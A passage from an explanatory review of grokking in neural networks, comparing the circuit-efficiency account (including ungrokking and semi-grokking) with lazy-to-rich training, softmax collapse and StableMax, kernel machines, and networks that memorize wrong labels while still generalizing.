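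To control the speed of learning, they made each strength the product of two numbers. Gradient descent changes each number at a rate proportional to the other, so a product of small numbers grows slowly at first. To control efficiency, they set the norm $P$ that each table requires at a strength of 1. At strength $w$, the required norm is $w^{1/\kappa}P$, where $\kappa$ describes how quickly logits grow with the weights. In a plain ReLU network with $\kappa$ layers and no biases, for example, doubling every weight multiplies the logits by $2^\kappa$.

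| Run | Norm at strength 1, generalizing / memorizing | Starting value that sets the speed, generalizing / memorizing | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three ingredients | 1 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Test loss falls long after training loss |
| Generalizing less efficient | 4 / 2 | 0.005 / 1 | Test loss stays high |
| Equal speeds | 1 / 2 | 1 / 1 | Training and test loss fall together |

In the run with all three ingredients, the generalizing table did not grow noticeably until around step 2,500. It then replaced the memorizing one, and the total norm fell.

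Whether the less efficient circuit disappears completely depends on $\kappa$. Varma and colleagues prove that if $\kappa$ is at least 2, the best solution gives all the strength to the most efficient circuit. If $\kappa$ is below 2, every circuit keeps some strength, in proportion to $P^{-2\kappa/(2-\kappa)}$. They used $\kappa = 1.2$ in the simulation, so the generalizing table should be 2³, or 8, times as strong as the memorizing one at the best solution. Similarly, an investor does best by putting all the money into the best option when returns are increasing, but by spreading it when returns are diminishing.

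The simulation shows that the explanation is coherent, but not that it is true of any real network, because Varma and colleagues set the efficiencies and speeds by hand. In a real network, researchers have to measure them.

Parts of the idea are older. Pope (2022), in *Hypothesis*, suggested that gradient descent favors general circuits because more of the training examples reinforce them. Rohin Shah, who later co-led the work on efficiency, replied in the comments that memorizing takes many parameters and that only one example reinforces each stored answer. Davies, Langosco and Krueger (2023), in *Unifying Grokking and Double Descent*, explained grokking by patterns that differ in how fast a network learns them and how well they generalize. Varma and colleagues find their own three ingredients in that explanation and consider efficiency a more specific version of the general training bias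 it describes.

*A Tale of Two Circuits* (Merrill, Tsilivis and Shukla, 2023) observed a competition inside real networks. The networks were trained to compute the product of three particular inputs out of 40, each of them 1 or −1. As test accuracy jumped, only six or eight neurons out of 1,000 came to determine the network's predictions. Their weights grew rapidly while the other neurons' weights shrank.

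### Why memorizing gets more expensive

The simulation assumes that generalizing is more efficient, so Varma and colleagues had to explain why. Their explanation uses the smallest norm with which a network can give every training example a sufficiently large logit. Adding an example adds a requirement, so this norm can't go down. It stays the same if the network already handles the new example, and otherwise it probably goes up. A generalizing circuit gets the new example right without any change, but a memorizing circuit has to store it.

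Memorizing should therefore become less efficient as the training set grows, while the efficiency of generalizing stays constant. With only a handful of examples, memorizing is presumably more efficient. The critical dataset size is the point at which the two are equally efficient.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that to produce the same logit, the generalizing circuit needs 200 units of squared norm and the memorizing circuit needs 0.1 units per example. They need the same amount at 2,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, memorizing needs only 100 units, so weight decay favors it. With 3,830 examples, about the number in Nanda and colleagues' main run, memorizing needs 383 units, nearly twice as much as generalizing. Weight decay multiplies both amounts by $\alpha/2$, so changing its strength doesn't change the number of examples at which they are equal. The table for addition modulo 41 has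 only 1,681 entries, so if the same numbers applied, memorizing would always need less squared norm than generalizing.

The number of examples matters because small weights don't favor the right rule by themselves. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) illustrates this with a two-weight model that predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$. The model starts with weights of −1 and 1 and trains on the single example 1 + 1 = 2. Gradient descent first takes the weights to about 0 and 2, which fits the example but gives 10 for 3 + 5. Weight decay then slowly moves them to about 1 and 1. Those are the smallest weights that fit the example, and they happen to perform ordinary addition.

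But the example 1 + 1 = 2 also fits the rule "double the second number". If that had been the right rule, weight decay would have moved the model away from it. A second example with the inputs 1 and 2 would have prevented this, since addition gives 3 and doubling gives 4. Weight decay leads to the right rule only when fitting the examples with a wrong rule takes larger weights, and the argument about dataset size is that this eventually happens with enough examples.

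### Measuring the efficiency of each circuit

The first prediction was that memorizing becomes less efficient with more data while generalizing does not. To test it, Varma and colleagues needed networks that each had only one kind of circuit, so they trained one-layer transformers on the inputs for addition modulo 113. For memorizing networks, they gave the inputs random labels so there was no rule to find. For generalizing networks, they used the real labels and large training sets, and kept only networks in which cosines of $a+b-c$ made up more than 95% of the size of the logits.

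Researchers trained many memorizing networks and many generalizing ones, varying the seed, dataset size and weight decay, and recorded the correct answer's logit and the parameter norm. As predicted, the norm rose with the number of examples among memorizing networks with similar logits, but stayed flat among generalizing networks.

Efficiency also varied widely between seeds, and some memorizing networks were more efficient than some generalizing ones. Varma and colleagues suspect that networks with different key frequencies differ in efficiency. The averages support the account, but they don't show which circuit is more efficient in a particular run.

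Random labels are also an imperfect stand-in for memorized addition. Because $a+b$ equals $b+a$, a network could store one answer for both. Merrill and colleagues found evidence of this in a transformer that had not yet grokked, which got about as many unseen sums right as it could by swapping the two numbers and looking up the answer. With 30% of the table in the training set, storing one answer for sums that appear in both orders would save about 15% of the entries. This would shift the critical dataset size somewhat, but the amount to memorize would still grow with the dataset.

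### Making a network lose its ability to generalize

If efficiency determines which circuit survives, a network that has already learned to add should return to memorizing when its training set becomes small enough. Varma and colleagues call this ungrokking. They predicted that test accuracy would fall sharply around the critical dataset size.

Researchers tested this by training networks on the full addition table until they got every sum right, then continuing the training on a small random subset. In one set of 70 runs, the subsets had between 390 and 1,494 pairs. With the smallest subsets, accuracy on the removed pairs fell to almost zero while training accuracy stayed at 100%, but with the larger ones, the networks could still add. The change happened over a fairly narrow range of sizes, where some networks ended with middling accuracy.

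Ungrokking is the most impressive of the four results because the networks had seen every pair, already had a working circuit, and received no contradictory examples. In an interview for the podcast AXRP (2024), Varma points out that some other explanations of grokking don't predict it. If grokking were only a matter of finding a good way to represent the numbers, or of finding the right solution by chance, we wouldn't expect a network that had already done so to return to memorizing. Ungrokking is also more specific than catastrophic forgetting, in which networks lose old skills when they train on something new, because in ungrokking the training data only shrinks.

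The third prediction was that the strength of weight decay shouldn't affect how much data a network needs to keep generalizing, because stronger weight decay raises the penalty on both circuits in the same proportion. Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment with different strengths, and the curves of final test accuracy against dataset size almost coincided. They also tried nine other arithmetic and permutation tasks. Ungrokking occurred in many of them, and the threshold was independent of weight decay in most.

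This is compatible with Power and colleagues' finding that weight decay greatly reduced the amount of data needed, because they trained for a limited time and weight decay affects how quickly a network generalizes. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) estimates from a fitted formula that doubling the weight decay shortens the time to generalization by about a third, and doubling the amount of data shortens it by about three quarters. A network with strong weight decay can therefore generalize before training ends when one with weak weight decay would not, even if both would generalize eventually.

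### Stopping halfway

At the critical dataset size, neither circuit has an advantage. Varma and colleagues reasoned that training would then end with either one circuit or a mixture of the two. A mixture would produce semi-grokking, a late rise to middling test accuracy. Finding semi-grokking supports the theory, but its absence wouldn't have refuted it, because the theory allows both outcomes.

Varma and colleagues trained 10 networks at each of 20 dataset sizes between 1,500 and 2,050, slightly above their estimate of the critical size, because networks take far longer to grok as the training set shrinks. At least 6 of the 200 runs ended in clear semi-grokking, including one with a test accuracy of 83%. Many others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of epochs before generalizing completely. In one run with 1,532 examples, test accuracy rose to about 55% after 8 million epochs and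 stayed there for another 10 million. Then the parameter norm suddenly dropped and accuracy rose to 100%. They think the network had learned a more efficient generalizing circuit, although they did not reverse-engineer the circuits to check.

Six runs out of 200 is a small number, and Varma and colleagues guess that many of the semi-grokking networks would have generalized fully with more training. If so, their plateaus would be evidence of slow learning rather than of settled mixtures of equally efficient circuits.

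The thresholds also differ between the experiments. Networks that started from random weights reached about 70% test accuracy with around 2,000 examples. Networks that had already learned to add fell to about 70% with only 800 to 1,000. If the critical dataset size depended only on the efficiency of the two methods, the starting weights wouldn't matter. Varma and colleagues conclude that the critical dataset size is "an oversimplified concept", because the starting weights affect which circuits training finds.

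They also found that, on small training sets, networks that began with a generalizing circuit always ended with a lower training loss than networks that began from random weights, so the randomly started networks had not reached the best available solution. The account describes which mixture of circuits would be best, but training doesn't always reach that mixture.

### Later tests

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) bears on the claim about speed. Song and Ye trained small transformers of many sizes on half of the table for modular division. They also trained them on equally large sets of random labels to time memorization separately. Larger networks memorized much faster. According to their fitted formula, a network took about 37 epochs to memorize a training set that filled a tenth of its estimated capacity, and about 3,100 to memorize one that filled half.

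Below a certain size, networks generalized sooner than they could memorize random labels, and they showed no delay in generalizing. This included networks large enough to store the whole training set. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where generalizing and memorizing random labels took equally long, although there was a systematic discrepancy. Song and Ye also extrapolated their formulas to larger tables and predicted that no network size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. At the primes 197 and 199, none of the sizes they tried grokked in all ten runs.

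These results resemble the simulation in which equal speeds removed the delay. They suggest that memorization has to come first for grokking to occur, but they don't test why the generalizing circuit later replaces the memorizing one. The measured time to generalize may also include some time the network spends memorizing.

Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) tested the claim about norms more directly in *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*. They trained plain two-layer networks to add modulo 59, using 40% of the pairs. When the norm was not controlled, the networks generalized once it had fallen to about 54.6. The researchers then repeated the runs, but starting at some point after memorization, they rescaled the weights after every step to hold the norm at a chosen value.

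| Norm held at | 46.4 | 54.6 | 62.8 | 71.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median steps to generalize | 1,492 | 4,077 | 13,426 | 27,925 |

Networks generalized at every one of these norms, though a few runs at the highest needed more than the original limit of 30,000 steps. Over most of the range, raising the norm by a tenth of its usual value roughly doubled the time to generalize. Rescaling the weights once had little effect, because training soon brought the norm back.

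This rules out the simple version of the efficiency account, in which a network generalizes only because its norm falls. But efficiency still matters when the norm is fixed, because moving some of that norm from an inefficient circuit to an efficient one produces larger logits on the training pairs, and so a lower loss. The account can also explain why high norms cause delays. A larger norm allows larger logits, so the memorizing circuit can make the training loss extremely small, leaving little gradient to drive a change. That explanation is plausible but untested, since Truong and colleagues didn't intervene on the circuits.

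Another of their findings agrees with Varma and colleagues' first prediction. In networks trained without any rescaling, the norm at the moment of generalization stayed between 54.8 and 56.4 as the training set grew from 30% to 65% of the table. One would expect this if a generalizing circuit needs the same norm however many examples there are, and if little of the memorizing circuit remains by then.

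The relationship was much weaker in transformers with layer normalization, which rescales the activations inside a network. Weights before this step can grow or shrink without changing the logits, so the total norm isn't a good basis for measuring a circuit's efficiency. Large language models normally include a step of this kind, so efficiency would need a different definition for them.

*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) reports pairs of checkpoints with nearly identical weight norms and very different test accuracies. This refutes the idea that the norm alone determines generalization. It is still consistent with the efficiency account, in which two networks can have the same norm but divide it differently between the memorizing and generalizing circuits.

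### Can networks generalize below the critical size?

In *When Data Falls Short*, Singh, Belilovsky and Aljundi (2025) report that networks can generalize from less than the critical amount of data with help from a trained network. Their small transformers failed to generalize from 25% or less of the table for addition modulo 107, which they take to be the critical size. They then used knowledge distillation, training the same kind of network to imitate the output probabilities of another that had already learned addition modulo 113. These student networks generalized from 20% of the table, with or without weight decay, and their weight norms increased.

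This result isn't a clear test of Varma and colleagues' critical dataset size. Twenty percent of the table is about 2,290 pairs, more than the 1,500 to 2,050 from which some of their networks eventually generalized without a teacher. The difference is probably the length of training, since Singh and colleagues stopped after at most 30,000 epochs while Varma and colleagues continued for millions. *An Exploratory Replica-Overlap Probe of the Grokking Transition* (2026) reports a similar pattern. None of 16 networks generalized from 25% of the table modulo 113 within 40,000 epochs, while 11 of 16 did from 30%, most of them late in training, so a threshold measured this way depends on how long the networks are trained.

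Distillation also trains the network on a teacher's probabilities, which contain more information than the answer alone. They could therefore make the generalizing circuit easier to find or the memorizing one less efficient. The rising norms are a problem for the claim that weight decay drives grokking by shrinking the network. They are less of a problem for the efficiency explanation, because efficiency is the ratio of logit size to parameter norm, and the logits can grow faster than the norm.

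Network size also seems to matter. *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (2024) found that wider transformers needed less data to reach near-perfect accuracy on addition modulo 113. If that reflects a lower critical data size and not only faster learning, then width must make generalizing more efficient relative to memorizing, which the original argument doesn't explain. *Critical Data Size of Language Models from a Grokking Perspective* (2024) looked for a similar threshold in networks that classify film and business reviews. Its experiments used weaker regularization, larger initial weights and less data than usual to make the transition visible, so it is hard to tell how much the threshold matters in ordinary training.

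### How much of the training question this answers

The efficiency account explains why a network trained on 3,830 pairs ends up with the Fourier algorithm while one that continues training on 390 pairs loses it. The algorithm itself explains only how a finished network adds. The efficiency account also fits the interventionist standard better than an analysis of a finished network would, because Varma and colleagues changed the data and the training and observed which kind of network resulted. Under this account, changing the strength of weight decay should not affect the final result, and the experiments confirm this.

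Nobody has changed efficiency directly in a real network, though. Changing the number of examples changes how efficient memorizing is, but it also changes how much evidence the network gets about the rule. Ungrokking partly answers this objection, since networks that ungrok had already learned the generalizing circuit and didn't need evidence to find it. A more decisive experiment would make one circuit less efficient without changing the data, for example by penalizing only some of the weights, and check whether the threshold moves as predicted.

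The account also assumes that an efficient generalizing circuit is available. With random labels there is none, which explains why networks trained on them only memorize. But $x^3 + xy^2 + y$ modulo 97 is a rule, and Power and colleagues' networks still failed to generalize after training on 95% of its table. The generalizing circuit for this rule may be too inefficient, or training may take too long to find it, but either explanation would fit any failure unless someone measures the efficiency or the time independently. For the same reason, the account can't be used to predict the critical dataset size for a new task. Varma confirmed in the interview that it gives no number for this size.

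It also doesn't explain why generalizing circuits develop slowly. Varma and colleagues borrow a suggestion from Adam Jermyn and Buck Shlegeris that a generalizing circuit has several parts which are useful only together. A network can memorize answers one at a time, and each one reduces the loss immediately. But a good embedding barely reduces the loss until later layers can use it, and those layers can't do anything useful until the embedding is good. Each part therefore grows slowly until the others are in place. The simulation models this by multiplying two numbers, which shows only what would happen if the parts depended on each other in this way. Varma says the paper leaves the slow development "very much" unexplained.

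The theory treats the circuits as independent, each with its own norm, which he calls "completely unrealistic". In real networks, the weights that matter for memorizing overlap with those that later matter for generalizing far more than chance would predict. One memorizing circuit may also gradually turn into another instead of simply getting weaker. He defends the simplified theory because it makes good predictions anyway. That is a fair reason to use it to predict what training will produce, but it doesn't explain how training takes one circuit apart and builds the other from some of the same weights.

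Varma and colleagues regard their explanation's reliance on weight decay as its biggest limitation, because networks sometimes grok without it. They argue that this makes the explanation incomplete but not wrong. They speculate that gradient descent may itself favor efficient circuits and that weight decay adds to this effect, which would explain why grokking without weight decay is possible but slow. Their experiments don't test this. Their theorem does cover penalties on other measures of weight size, so the general argument doesn't depend on the usual norm. Truong and colleagues cite work in which penalties that favor sparse or low-rank weights also produced grokking, often while the usual norm grew.

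The reply matters more if the account is meant to explain generalization beyond arithmetic. Varma and colleagues suggest that the account could help explain why networks that can memorize random labels generalize when the labels are real, a puzzle raised by Zhang and colleagues. But Zhang and colleagues' Inception network generalized nearly as well without weight decay, so weight decay was not the main reason it found a solution that generalized. Classifying photographs also probably doesn't offer a clear choice between two methods, as modular addition does. Varma and colleagues note that their explanation requires a gap between memorizing and generalizing circuits, with no intermediate circuits, whereas a network that processes language needs many circuits for spelling, grammar, arithmetic and so on, each with its own learning speed and efficiency.

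## What other accounts explain the delay before generalization?

The efficiency account doesn't explain why grokking can occur without weight decay or why generalizing circuits develop slowly. Other researchers have investigated whether the delay comes from a network's initial features or from rounding errors, and some have reproduced it without a neural network. Some of this work competes with the efficiency account, and some explains what it leaves out.

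### Fitting the data before learning features

A network's features are the quantities its inner layers compute from an input, such as the waves in the Fourier circuit. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023) propose in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics* that a network groks when it first fits its training data with its initial random features and learns better ones only later.

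The first stage is known as lazy training. The weights move so little that the output is almost a linear function of the change in the weights:

$$f(w,x) \approx f(w_0,x) + \nabla_w f(w_0,x)\cdot(w-w_0)$$

Here $w_0$ stands for the starting weights, and the gradient $\nabla_w f(w_0,x)$ gives how much the output for input $x$ would change if each weight moved slightly. During lazy training these gradients stay the same, so they act as a fixed set of features, and training only learns how to combine them. With enough weights, that suffices to fit the training set. During rich training the gradients change, and the network can develop features that suit the task.

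A lazy network in effect predicts the output for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs, where the similarity of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. The addition network receives numbers as arbitrary symbols, so at the start of training 60 + 50 is not especially similar to 55 + 55, even though the sums are equal. *A Survey on Grokking* (Bertolotti and Cazzola, 2026) reports that Mohamadi and others showed that a network confined to lazy training fails at modular addition unless it is trained on nearly all the pairs.

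To test their idea, Kumar and colleagues made networks more or less lazy by subtracting each network's initial output and multiplying the rest by a number $\alpha$. If $\alpha$ is large, tiny changes to the weights are enough to fit the labels, so the features hardly change. They also divided the learning rate by $\alpha^2$ so that the output would initially change at the same speed whatever the value of $\alpha$. In Nanda and colleagues' transformer, raising $\alpha$ lengthened the delay, and at $\alpha = 0.15$ there was almost no delay. Liu and colleagues had made networks grok on images of handwritten digits by enlarging the networks' initial weights. Kumar and colleagues kept those large weights and removed the delay by lowering $\alpha$, which suggests that large initial weights cause a delay by making the network lazy.

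They also ranked possible labelings of random inputs by how easily a network could learn them with its starting features. The network generalized at once on the easiest labeling, grokked on the 70th, and never generalized on the 100th from the data it had. Grokking therefore seems to need a task that the starting features handle badly, and enough data for the network to find better features.

In this account, weight decay ends lazy training. The features stay fixed only if the weights change in a coordinated way, and shrinking all the weights disrupts that coordination. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and weight decay at 1, the transformer generalized late. Raising weight decay to 5 removed the delay, and then raising $\alpha$ to 1.4 brought it back.

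### Does this compete with efficiency?

Multiplying the network's output by $\alpha$ scales the logits of the memorizing and generalizing circuits in the same proportion, so it shouldn't change their relative efficiency. It does change the delay, but this doesn't contradict Varma and colleagues' account, which takes the speed at which each circuit develops as given. Lazy training could be why the generalizing circuit develops slowly, which they leave unexplained.

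The disagreement is about the parameter norm. Kumar and colleagues trained a two-layer network with 100 neurons on 90% of the table for addition modulo 23. They used plain gradient descent without weight decay and replaced the usual loss with squared error, which penalizes the squared distance between each logit and a fixed target. The network grokked while its norm rose. They conclude that a generalizing solution need not have a smaller norm than the memorizing one that precedes it.

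The fixed targets strengthen this objection, because the larger norm can't simply be the result of logits that keep growing. But Varma and colleagues developed their theory for networks trained with weight decay and cross-entropy (the loss based on the right answer's probability). This network had neither, so the experiment shows only that grokking can also happen for another reason.

Ungrokking is the better test. Varma and colleagues found that a network that has already learned to add loses its good features when its training set shrinks. The move from lazy to rich training gives no reason to expect this loss. One could also repeat their ungrokking experiment at several values of $\alpha$. If relative efficiency decides the outcome, $\alpha$ should change how long the network takes to forget, but not the training set size at which it forgets. Kumar and colleagues used $\alpha$ to study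 the delay, but did not study this threshold.

### A sharp switch between two preferences

*Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking* (Lyu, Jin and colleagues, 2023) proves a version of the lazy-to-rich account in which the norm does matter. The proof applies to networks in which multiplying every weight by $c$ multiplies the output by a fixed power of $c$. The initial weights are a fixed starting point multiplied by a large number $s$, and the weight decay $\lambda$ is small.

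For a long time, such a network's weights shrink by a factor of about $e^{-\lambda t}$ while hardly changing direction. As long as they are still large, a tiny change of direction is enough to fit the training data, so training is lazy. Their scale falls from $s$ to about 1 at time

$$t \approx \frac{\ln s}{\lambda}$$

and lazy training breaks down around then. Slightly later, the network reaches weights that satisfy the first-order conditions for having the smallest norm that still fits every training example by a given margin. According to the formula, halving the weight decay doubles the delay, while making the initial weights ten times as large only adds a fixed amount of time.

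One of their examples is an ordinary multiplication table for the numbers 0 to 96, with 95% of the entries hidden. They prove that the lazy solution fills in a hidden entry correctly if it can copy a visible mirror-image entry, as with 3 × 5 and 5 × 3, and otherwise fills in 0. The network fitted the visible entries in about 10 steps, but its error on the hidden entries dropped only after about a million steps.

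They also trained a two-layer network on 40% of the table for addition modulo 97. It reached perfect training accuracy within a million steps and took roughly ten times as long to generalize. Larger initial weights or less weight decay delayed generalization further. Without weight decay, the network still eventually generalized perfectly, but test accuracy no longer rose sharply. In this setting, then, weight decay made the rise in test accuracy sudden but was not necessary for generalization.

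The late preference for small norms is close to what Varma and colleagues call efficiency. Lyu and colleagues add a reason why networks memorize first and why the switch to generalizing is abrupt. Their account can also accommodate ungrokking, unlike the version without weight decay, because the smallest weights that fit a handful of examples may be ones that memorize them.

For the same reason, the late preference can reduce test accuracy. Lyu and colleagues built a classification problem with 32 training examples in which the lazy solution was right. In what they call misgrokking, the network reached 100% test accuracy and then, after much more training on the same data, fell to nearly 50%, which is chance level for two classes.

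### How the lazy-to-rich account has fared

Later theorists have mostly built on this account. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) analyzes a fast lazy phase followed by a slow drift toward smaller norms, and treats weight decay as triggering or speeding up the transition. *A Spectral Theory of Grokking* (2026) connects the account to circuits by arguing that the error left over from the lazy phase later pushes the features toward waves. However, *To Grok Grokking* (2026), which proves that a form of linear regression groks, points out that nobody has yet fully proved that a neural network groks by moving from lazy to rich training. Lyu and colleagues' theorem doesn't provide that proof, presumably because weights that meet first-order conditions may not have the smallest norm and may not generalize.

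Nanda and colleagues' transformer, the network that matters most here, also poses a problem for this account. Kumar and colleagues found that it diverged from its linear approximation early in training but still grokked late, so they call the transition a "sufficient but not necessary" mechanism. Nanda and colleagues had also found that the Fourier circuit was forming during most of the flat stretch. Since $\alpha$ still controlled the delay in this transformer, the delay seems better described as a period of slow feature learning than as a long period with none.

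### When rounding stops learning

Networks trained with cross-entropy often fail to grok without weight decay. Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, trace many of these failures to the computer's arithmetic.

A network normally turns logits into probabilities with the softmax function, which raises $e$ to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total. If the right answer's logit is 22 higher than those of each of 112 wrong answers, the wrong answers' terms add up to only 3 × 10⁻⁸ of the right answer's term. Because 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, the computer rounds 1 + 3 × 10⁻⁸ to exactly 1. The right answer's probability is then 1, and the loss and the gradient for its logit are both 0.

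Prieto and colleagues call this softmax collapse. The logits for the wrong answers still receive tiny gradients, but these don't keep the network learning. When the researchers set the right answer's gradient to zero, generalization stopped in much the same way.

They trained networks with two hidden layers to add modulo 113, without weight decay, and varied the precision of the softmax. On training sets of intermediate size, test accuracy began to rise but stopped when collapse set in, which happened sooner with 32-bit numbers than with 64-bit ones. When the networks trained on 40% of the pairs, collapse came before test accuracy had improved at all, even at 64-bit precision. A network that memorizes without generalizing may therefore have stopped learning because of collapse.

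More precision only postpones collapse, so they also replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows far more slowly:

$$s(x) = \begin{cases} x+1 & \text{if } x \ge 0 \\ \dfrac{1}{1-x} & \text{if } x < 0 \end{cases}$$

They call the result StableMax. With a logit of 10 for the right answer and −10 for each of the 112 others, softmax gives the right answer a probability of 0.9999998, while StableMax gives it 0.52, which leaves enough loss to provide a gradient to learn from. With this change alone, networks trained on 40% of the pairs grokked without weight decay, and their norms rose substantially in the process.

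### Why the logits grow

Collapse explains why learning stops, but not why it is slow before that. Varma and colleagues proved that a network with perfect training accuracy can always lower the loss by scaling up its logits, without changing any prediction. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates soon pointed largely in the direction that scales up the logits. For the output layers, the cosine similarity between the updates and this direction reached 0.9, where 1 means the directions are the same.

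In many networks, scaling up the logits amounts to scaling up the weights $\theta$. The researchers therefore removed the part of the gradient that lies along the weights:

$$\nabla_\perp \mathcal{L} = \nabla\mathcal{L} - \frac{\theta\cdot\nabla\mathcal{L}}{\theta\cdot\theta}\,\theta$$

Networks trained this way generalized without first overfitting, and one reached 100% test accuracy within 400 steps. *Deep Neural Networks Training Efficiency* (2026), by other researchers, uses the same method to induce grokking in a small image classifier and examines how early in training one can apply it.

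On this view, weight decay helps because it pulls the weights back along the direction in which the loss pushes them out. The view also explains why Kumar and colleagues didn't need weight decay. With squared error, a logit can overshoot its target, so endless scaling doesn't keep lowering the loss. Prieto and colleagues report that networks with more than one hidden layer fail to generalize in those same settings, and the reason for this is less clear. They also suggest that when grokking occurs with cross-entropy and no weight decay, sudden jumps in the weights, which some optimizers produce late in training, may prevent complete collapse.

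The delay also depends on how the numbers are encoded. When Prieto and colleagues gave each number a random 14-digit binary code instead of its own symbol, training and test accuracy rose together. They attribute this to the codes making the pairs of numbers harder to memorize. That agrees with Varma and colleagues' simulation, in which generalization was delayed only when memorizing was faster than generalizing.

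The efficiency account can accommodate the modified-gradient result more easily than the StableMax result. The modified gradient is at right angles to the weights, so small steps leave the norm almost unchanged. Efficiency can favor the generalizing circuit even at a fixed norm, so the account would also predict generalization here. The StableMax networks, however, had no weight decay to penalize an inefficient circuit. Either gradient descent favors efficient circuits by itself, as Varma and colleagues speculate, or something other than efficiency is at work.

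To separate these possibilities, researchers could take a network that can already add and continue training it on a small subset of the pairs, using StableMax and no weight decay. If it returned to memorizing, a preference for efficient circuits would have to exist without weight decay. If it kept adding, weight decay would be doing more in Varma and colleagues' experiments than preventing rounding errors. Prieto and colleagues' main experiments don't separate the possibilities, because they follow networks that have not yet generalized. Their account mostly supplements the efficiency account, since it explains why training stalls but not why further training leads the network to add.

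### Grokking without a neural network

Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence in non-neural models*, produced grokking on modular arithmetic with kernel machines. A kernel machine predicts the answer for a new input by a weighted sum over the training examples, in which each example counts according to its similarity to the new input. One of the similarity measures they used is

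$$k(x,x') = (x^\top M x')^2$$

where the matrix $M$ determines which features of the inputs count. At first $M$ ignores everything except exact matches. The pair 20 + 30 then has a similarity of 1 to 20 + 7, which shares its first number, and a similarity of 0 to 25 + 25.

A kernel machine normally keeps the same $M$ throughout. Mallinar and colleagues used a method that updates it, the Recursive Feature Machine. The method first solves for the weights that fit the training data exactly. It then measures how sensitive the resulting predictions are to each direction in the input, averaged over the training examples, and builds a new $M$ that emphasizes the directions that mattered most. Then it starts again with the new $M$. There are no layers, no gradient descent and no weight decay. (The sensitivities are gradients, but with respect to the inputs, and nothing descends them.)

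With addition modulo 61, the training loss was zero in all 30 rounds. For the first eight rounds, test accuracy stayed near zero and test loss didn't change, even when the researchers measured the loss only on the right answer's score. Test accuracy then rose sharply to 100%.

The matrix $M$ was changing all along. The block of it that relates the first number to the second gradually became circulant, meaning that each row repeats the one above, shifted by one place. Its distance from this form fell almost steadily through the first ten rounds. Circulant matrices are closely connected to the Fourier algorithm because they rescale waves without otherwise altering them. The same structure appeared for multiplication once the researchers reordered the numbers by their discrete logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition.

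Mallinar and colleagues prove that a kernel machine with suitable circulant matrices computes exactly the Fourier algorithm. The proof assumes a separate matrix for each possible answer and a training set that contains every pair, so it doesn't show that such features generalize from only some of the pairs. In experiments, however, an ordinary kernel machine generalized when the researchers transformed its inputs with a random circulant matrix. Neural networks given inputs of this kind learned the task from 17.5% of the pairs within several hundred epochs, while networks given the usual inputs hadn't fully learned it after 3,000. Finding the features therefore appears to be the slow part of the task.

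### What the kernel result rules out

Because kernel machines also grok, Mallinar and colleagues argue that no general explanation of grokking can depend on the size of a network's weights, the efficiency of its circuits or the way gradient descent works. They also reject the move from lazy to rich training as a general explanation, because the kernel machine's features improve from the first round instead of staying fixed at first. In their neural networks, most measures of feature learning also began to improve early.

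A general explanation of grokking can't depend on gradient descent or weight decay, because neither is necessary for a long delay followed by a jump in generalization, even when the jump comes with Fourier-like features. But this doesn't show that they play no part when a neural network groks. To test whether weight decay matters in a particular network, one has to change it in that network. When Lyu and colleagues did this, the jump came at a different time.

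Kernel machines also have a bias toward small solutions. Among all the ways of fitting the data with the current features, exact kernel regression gives the one with the smallest norm, as defined by the kernel. An advocate of the efficiency explanation could try to define efficiency for kernel machines and then test the explanation by ungrokking. They would start from a learned $M$, continue training with fewer pairs, and see whether the circulant structure decays. Mallinar and colleagues start from an untrained $M$, so their experiments don't test this. They did find that test accuracy rises fairly sharply when around 25% of the table is used for training, so kernel machines may have a threshold to study.

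### Memorizing and generalizing neurons side by side

All these accounts concern networks in which memorizing gives way to generalizing, but a network trained with some wrong labels can do both at once. In *To grok or not to grok*, researchers trained a two-layer network of 500 neurons on half of the addition table modulo 97, with random labels on 35% of the training pairs. Without regularization, the network learned nearly all the wrong labels and still got nearly every unseen pair right.

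Zhang and colleagues' photograph classifiers had shown something similar, but nobody could point to the neurons responsible. Here it was possible, because a generalizing neuron has weights that form a wave. The researchers measured this by taking the strengths $\hat u_j$ of the different frequencies in a neuron's weights and computing

$$\frac{\sum_j |\hat u_j|^4}{\left(\sum_j |\hat u_j|^2\right)^2}$$

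which is high when a neuron concentrates on a single frequency and low when it spreads over many. The neurons fell into two groups. When the researchers removed neurons one at a time, starting with the least wave-like, the network gradually forgot the wrong labels but continued to add unseen pairs correctly. When they started with the most wave-like, it lost the ability to add but remembered the wrong labels.

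This is the clearest evidence that the two kinds of circuit can exist separately in one network. Varma and colleagues assume for simplicity that the circuits are independent. That is roughly true of this network, but it may not be true of a transformer trained on correct labels.

Weight decay reduced the number of memorizing neurons. With enough of it, the network output the true sums for the mislabeled training pairs, so its training accuracy was about 65% and its test accuracy 100%. Batch normalization, which rescales neurons' activations during training, had a similar effect, but it kept the memorizing neurons and reduced their output.

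*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment that used cross-entropy instead of squared error. The training set contained 80% of the pairs, and a tenth of those had random labels. The weight decay strengths in the table are not comparable between the two experiments.

| Experiment | Weight decay | Learns the wrong labels | Adds unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
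| *To grok or not to grok*, squared error | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| | 5 | Partly | Yes |
| | 15 | No | Yes |
| Wang and colleagues, cross-entropy | 0 | Yes | No |
| | 0.0001 | Yes | Yes |
| | 0.0005 | No | Yes |

The results of the two experiments differ only when there is no weight decay. One would expect this if cross-entropy leads to softmax collapse and squared error doesn't, although the networks also differed in other ways. Repeating Wang and colleagues' first run with StableMax would be a simple test of this explanation.

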